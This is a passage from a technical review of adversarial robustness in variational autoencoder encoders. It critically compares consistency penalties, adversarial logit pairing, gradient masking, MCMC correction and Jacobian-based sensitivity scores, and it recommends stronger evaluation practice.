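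| COCO, SRL-VAE | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| COCO, SRL-VAE without the originality term | 26.55 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 15.46 |
| ImageNet, original | 23.53 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet, SRL-VAE | 24.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 3.09 |

The PSNR gain on COCO means that squared error is about 16% lower. Reconstruction FID also improves, but LPIPS gets slightly worse. By these scores, the encoder gained protection against old perturbations with almost no loss of reconstruction quality on clean images.

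Showing that adversarial training caused the improvement would require training the same encoder for the same 5,000 steps, with the same loss and images but without perturbations. Lee and colleagues do not report this control. It matters because the loss also changed. The original VAE's training rewarded realistic texture, through an additional network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. The fine-tuning loss consists only of squared error, LPIPS and the originality term. Removing the reward for texture would probably raise PSNR even without any attack.

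Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders*, a page on two fine-tuned versions of the same VAE, suggests how much ordinary fine-tuning can improve reconstruction. Fine-tuning the decoder with a loss that emphasised squared error raised PSNR on the same kind of COCO test from 23.4 to 24.5, a gain of 1.1 compared with SRL-VAE's 0.78. The page describes the resulting pictures as somewhat smoother. This is not a matched control, since Stability AI trained the decoder instead of the encoder and for hundreds of thousands of steps. The two sources also report different FIDs for the original model (4.99 and 8.79), so only changes within each source are comparable. Still, SRL-VAE's gain is no larger than ordinary fine-tuning can produce, and a proper control might score higher than SRL-VAE. In that case, the adversarial part of the training would be reducing reconstruction quality in a way the published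 comparison does not show.

The version without the originality term shows how misleading PSNR can be. Its squared error is the lowest in the table, about half the original encoder's, but its LPIPS and reconstruction FID are by far the worst, as one would expect if its reconstructions were blurry.

Weakening SRL-VAE's originality term makes the encoder more robust, but removing the term altogether made clean images look much worse. Although SRL-VAE may beat the original encoder on most clean-image scores, making it even more robust would probably reduce the quality of clean images.

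They also trained a new denoiser on each encoder's representations and generated 50,000 images with it. FID was 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with SRL-VAE, so the new representations are about as easy to learn from, at least early in training. Both denoisers made only ten passes through ImageNet, and with FID above 90 their images were still far from realistic, so this test could have missed a difference in final quality.

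## What the attacks used as tests can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for consistency penalties comes from failed attacks. If PGD finds no perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, either none exists within the radius or the search missed it, and the score is the same in both cases. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure and can be far too high, as it was for a consistency penalty in the best-known example.

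### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, March 2018) proposed a penalty that grows with the distance between a classifier's logits for a clean image and its logits for an attacked version of that image. Logits are the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. On ImageNet, adversarial training alone kept 3.9% accuracy when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. With the penalty, accuracy was 27.9%. The attacks had at most 10 steps.

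Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the published evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy dropped significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong answer counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the refutation applies to the released models and not strictly to the published figure.

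In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) then tested another released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when the attack used more steps, larger steps and 100 random starting points. They also trained models with two penalties from the original paper that take less compute and need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two random images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. The table gives accuracy on MNIST when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

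| Training | 40 small steps, 1 start (%) | 200 large steps, 1 start (%) | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, classification loss on clean images only | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training alone | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The method in the third row is the most similar to the Smooth Encoder, because attacked images enter its training only through the penalty. It kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, but on Tiny ImageNet its accuracy fell from 17.2% to 0.8%. So a penalty on attacked images can work on an easy dataset and fail almost completely on a harder one. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the method's small gains over adversarial training are real.

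### Masked gradients

PGD relies on gradients to find damaging perturbations. A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless for this search without removing the perturbations. The loss may be so flat around an image that the gradient almost vanishes, or so uneven that the search stops at a minor peak. Engstrom et al. and Mosbach et al. both plotted the loss around individual images and found that it was bumpier in models trained with logit pairing.

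For example, suppose an encoder has one input t and one output, 3t + 0.05 sin(200t), and the attacker may move t by up to 0.1 from zero. A search that starts just above zero and takes small uphill steps stops at t = 0.009, because the output starts to fall beyond that point. The output has moved by 0.08 there, compared with 0.35 at t = 0.1. Only about 15% of random starting points lead to t = 0.1, but trying ten of them succeeds about 80% of the time. Taking steps longer than the ripples from the sine term also helps. The ripples provide no protection, since without them the attacker could move the output by only 0.30. An image has hundreds of pixels, and good starting points may be much rarer, which would explain why Mosbach and colleagues needed so many starts.

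Switching to an attack that does not compute gradients is not a sufficient check of robustness. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from its values at random nearby points. When run from a single starting point, SPSA left the logit-squeezing model on MNIST with 54.1% accuracy, although the model's true accuracy under attack is at most 5.0%.

Encoders can mask gradients in their own ways. Most units in the contractive autoencoder were in the flat ends of the sigmoid, where they pass on very little gradient. If a classifier receives a random sample from a VAE's encoder, the attacker gets a different gradient each time and has to average over many samples. Cemgil and colleagues avoided this problem by training and attacking their classifiers on the encoder's mean.

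Training on weak attacks is another warning sign. Kannan and colleagues describe earlier work in which a classifier trained on one-step attacks resisted other one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. The deterministic autoencoder of Saseendran and colleagues is also trained on one-step attacks. Its scores barely changed when it was trained on PGD instead, which is reassuring, but testing it against an attack with many more steps and starts would give better evidence.

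### Attack budgets in the encoder studies

Multiplying the number of steps by the number of starts gives the number of gradients the attacker computes for each image.

| Experiment | Steps | Starts | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, MNIST | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Smooth Encoder | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Autoencoding VAE, ColorMNIST | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Autoencoding VAE, faces | 20 | 10 | 200 |
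| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

Logit squeezing still scored 39.0% after an attack that used 200 gradients per image, so attacks with budgets like those in the encoder studies could make a defence that masks gradients look useful. The attack on the Smooth Encoder was the strongest that Cemgil and colleagues tried. The encoder's accuracy was typically much higher with 50 steps and no restarts, so it might have fallen further with more than 1,000 gradients.

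The Smooth Encoder results give some evidence that the attacks had useful gradients. The encoder trained at a radius of 0.1 resisted most attacks at that radius but almost none at 0.2. Since the attacks usually succeeded at 0.2, their failures at 0.1 were probably not due to a lack of useful gradients.

The evidence is less clear for the Autoencoding VAE, whose accuracy fell more gradually as the radius grew. This could be real robustness, or the search could be getting stuck for some images. Getting stuck might also explain why adding the Smooth Encoder's penalty, with a training radius of 0.1, seemed to reduce accuracy at 0.2. Running the search from a few hundred random starts at a radius of 0.2 would test this with little compute.

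An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Both methods change only how the encoder is trained, so ordinary PGD on the trained weights already tests the whole defence. Adapting the attack would mean changing the search, for instance by trying other step sizes and losses or by starting from perturbations that worked on a plain VAE. Saseendran and colleagues retrained both models and attacked them with the standard latent-space and maximum-damage attacks. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak copied the published accuracies of both models without attacking them again. Neither comparison therefore shows how the models would perform against an adaptive attack.

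### Comparing scores between models

The attack loss is the distance that remains between the attacked input's representation and the target's when a latent-space attack ends. A large attack loss does not by itself show that the model resisted, because the distance is measured in the units of the model's own latent space. Suppose one encoder places the original and target 10 apart and the attack reduces this to 5, while another places them 1 apart and the attack reduces this to 0.9. The first encoder has the larger attack loss, even though the attack covered half the distance there and only a tenth in the second.

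Saseendran and colleagues plot these losses but warn that they may not be comparable across models, because each model's regularisation changes the scale of its representations. The Lipschitz-VAE would have an advantage because its representations spread far beyond the prior. Dividing the distance remaining after the attack by the distance before it would correct for a uniform change of scale.

They also compare reconstructions and the accuracy of a classifier trained on each model's representations, neither of which depends on the latent scale. Reconstruction similarity has a different weakness, because a decoder that always produced the same grey picture would get a perfect score under a maximum-damage attack. The score is therefore informative only together with the quality of clean reconstructions. In a targeted attack, one should also measure how similar the reconstruction is to the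 target before the attack, since two MNIST digits already share most of their black background.

The visibility of a perturbation is also informative, because perturbations under the same length limit can change an image's visible structure by different amounts. In the latent-space attacks on MNIST with a Euclidean radius of 5, the structural similarity between the original and perturbed images was 0.87 for the VAE and 0.80 for Saseendran and colleagues' model, so the perturbations changed the images more for the latter.

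Most of these baselines were trained by people proposing a competing method, and the results can depend on who trains them. In Saseendran and colleagues' experiments, the β-TCVAE was more robust than a plain VAE on all four datasets, but Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent improvement. Under their encoder attacks at a radius of 0.1, the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions was 0.70 for both models on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.52 for the β-TCVAE and 0.59 for the VAE. The two groups used different norms and networks, so their results could both be correct. FARE's accuracy also differed by 16 points between two groups' experiments on CLIP.

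Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the reconstruction scores of both papers by Cemgil and colleagues, and contacted that group about the scores. Kuzina and colleagues' own plain VAE had a reconstruction error of 261 on ColorMNIST, compared with the published 1369, and an FID of 2.1, compared with 12.4. The discrepancy concerns image quality and is not by itself a reason to doubt the adversarial accuracies.

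### Rare attributes in CelebA

The results on faces also need to be compared with how common each attribute is. If few faces have an attribute, a classifier that always predicts "no" has high accuracy, and no perturbation can change its prediction. The next table lists each attribute's approximate frequency in CelebA's labels beside the results for the 20-step Smooth Encoder and the Autoencoding VAE, both attacked at a radius of 0.1.

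| Attribute | Faces with it (%) | Always "no" (%) | Smooth Encoder, no attack (%) | Smooth Encoder, attacked (%) | Autoencoding VAE, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 2 | 98 | 97.4 | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| Mustache | 4 | 96 | 95.7 | 84.4 | 89.8 |
| Straight hair | 21 | 79 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 72.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 7 | 93 | 95.7 | 33.0 | 71.7 |
| Smiling | 48 | 52 | 85.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Lipstick | 47 | 53 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 6.5 |

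Cemgil and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the interpretation here is inferred from the frequencies. For Bald, Mustache and Straight hair, the Smooth Encoder's accuracy without an attack is no better than always answering "no". The classifiers may have learned little about these attributes, and under attack they score below the constant answer. Since 2% of faces are bald, a classifier could get every bald face wrong and still have an accuracy of 86.5%. On Smiling and Lipstick, where the classifier has to use the representation to do well, almost no accuracy remains under attack.

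However, rarity can't fully explain the high scores, because the plain VAE also scored 0.0% under attack on Bald and Mustache. Without an attack, its accuracy was 97.8% and 96.1%, also close to that of always answering "no". Most faces probably lie far from the decision boundary for a rare attribute, but the attack could still push the VAE's representations across it, and it usually failed to do this with the Smooth Encoder. The high scores are therefore evidence that the penalty prevents very large movements, while Smiling tests whether it prevents the smaller ones that matter for a balanced task. Eyeglasses shows that a rare attribute isn't always easy to defend.

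This also weakens the evidence that robustness carries over to classifiers trained on few labels. The experiments covered only Bald and Mustache, and a classifier needs very few labels to learn to answer "no" almost every time. Averaging the accuracies on faces with and without the attribute would solve both problems, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would then score 50%, however rare the attribute is.

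### Correcting the representation when the model is used

Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained VAE unchanged and correct its representations afterwards. They assume an attack moves the representation to a point from which the decoder is unlikely to produce the image the encoder received. Their correction uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution through many small random moves.

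1. Encode the perturbed image xₐ to get a starting point z.
2. Give z a random momentum and simulate its movement for several steps, using the gradient of log p(xₐ | z) + log p(z). The gradient pulls z towards representations that fit both the image and the prior.
3. Accept the new point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation, or else keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically hundreds of times, then pass z to the decoder or the classifier.

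If the chain runs long enough, its samples follow the true posterior p(z | xₐ), which depends only on the decoder and the prior. The encoder only supplies the starting point. Kuzina and colleagues prove that the distance between the corrected distribution for xₐ and the encoder's distribution for the clean image x is at most the sum of three terms: the error from stopping the chain early, the encoder's approximation error on the clean image, and a term that vanishes as the perturbation shrinks. The last term is small only for sufficiently small perturbations, so the theorem does not certify any radius.

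On ColorMNIST, the correction had very different effects on reconstruction and classification.

| Measure | VAE | VAE with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of clean and attacked reconstructions, radius 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Digit accuracy, no attack (%) | 100 | 42 |
| Digit accuracy at 0.1 (%) | 4 | 16 |
| Colour accuracy, no attack (%) | 100 | 100 |
| Colour accuracy at 0.1 (%) | 6 | 68 |

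The near-perfect reconstructions suggest that the original weakness lay mainly in the encoder, since the same decoder can find a good representation of the perturbed image. This agrees with Cemgil and colleagues' diagnosis. The correction also lowered the reconstruction error on clean images from 261 to 206, but it made digit classification on them much worse. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained on the encoder's means and then received samples from a different distribution. Retraining it on corrected representations might help. As published, the method is far weaker on this task than the two consistency penalties, which both kept accuracy close to 90% at the same radius.

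In these tests, the attacker did not know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues justify this by noting that the correction needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have. That assumption may be reasonable for a private decoder, but not for a published autoencoder. They also ran an attack that accounted for the sampling step and found it much harder to construct.

That result is hard to interpret because a long chain of random moves can mask gradients. A stronger attacker could average gradients over several runs, or look for a starting point from which the chain would get stuck near a different image. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated adaptive attacks exist for classifiers and leave their use on VAEs to future work. The defense also slows the model down. Kuzina and colleagues tried up to 1,000 sampling steps per image, and more steps gave better protection.

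### Measuring sensitivity without a search

A different approach is to compute the most sensitive direction directly. In *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, Khan and Storkey combine the Jacobians of the encoder's mean and standard deviation, Jμ and Jσ, into the matrix

G = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ.

If the sampling noise is the same before and after a small perturbation δ, the sampled representation moves by an average squared distance of about δᵀGδ. Of all perturbations of a given length, the one along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue moves the representation furthest. In the linear example with one sensitive pixel, this eigenvalue is 3² = 9 and the eigenvector changes only that pixel.

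Khan and Storkey took a single step in this direction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. The images looked almost unchanged, but their reconstructions were very different. The direction is computed from the encoder alone, so this is further evidence that the weakness is in the encoder.

They propose the largest eigenvalue as a robustness score. They trained 50 β-VAEs on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with β between 0.01 and 10, and the score fell as β rose. However, like the attack loss, the score depends on the scale of the latent space. A large β pulls representations towards the centre, so part of the fall may come from this shrinkage.

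The same concern applies to their finding that damaging the reconstruction takes larger steps when β is larger. Their formula multiplies the step by the eigenvalue, so if the experiments follow it, a model with a smaller eigenvalue receives a smaller perturbation at the same nominal step size.

A variant in their supplement replaces G with a matrix that also includes the decoder's Jacobian, so it measures movement in the reconstruction. This removes the scale problem and would compare models better, but it no longer measures the encoder alone.

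Their other score, the von Neumann entropy −Σλₖ log λₖ of the eigenvalues λₖ, is harder to use. If the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1, as the usual definition requires, the score is higher when they are more equal. Four equal eigenvalues give 1.39, and a single non-zero one gives 0. Their interpretation is the reverse, that a high value indicates a few dominant directions. Without this scaling, the score depends on both the balance between directions and their overall size.

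Like any measure based on the Jacobian, both scores can fail to detect that an encoder is flat at the data points but steep a short distance away. PGD is also least effective where the encoder is flat, so a low eigenvalue and a failed attack can both miss the same steep region. Khan and Storkey tested β-VAEs and a training method that mixes pairs of images, but not the Smooth Encoder, the Autoencoding VAE or the MCMC correction.

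### What a convincing evaluation would contain

For an encoder trained with a consistency penalty, the central test should be PGD through the frozen encoder and a newly trained classifier. Mosbach and colleagues recommend a grid search over the step size and number of steps, along with many random starts. Evaluators should keep increasing the budget until accuracy stops falling, and publish the whole curve. They should also try several losses, since Kuzina and colleagues found that no single objective consistently produced the most damaging encoder attacks. For each image, they should count only the most damaging result.

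Some controls can reveal a broken attack. If the radius is large enough to turn any image plain grey, accuracy should fall to chance level or below, because the classifier can then receive the same picture for every class. A larger radius should never give higher accuracy, since every smaller perturbation is still allowed. If perturbations made for a plain VAE do more damage than those made for the defended encoder, the search on the defended encoder failed to find a more damaging perturbation. For small networks, a certificate would give a lower limit on accuracy under attack, to compare with the upper limit given by the attack.

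The baselines should include the same network trained without the penalty, on the same data and for the same length of time, and one trained with random neighbours. Every network should be trained several times and tested against the same attacks. Accuracy should be averaged over classes and reported alongside the score of a constant answer, and at least some tasks should have balanced classes.

Researchers should publish their weights and attack code. Engstrom and colleagues could test adversarial logit pairing within four months because Kannan and colleagues had released both. Engstrom's group began by changing one setting, the number of attack steps.
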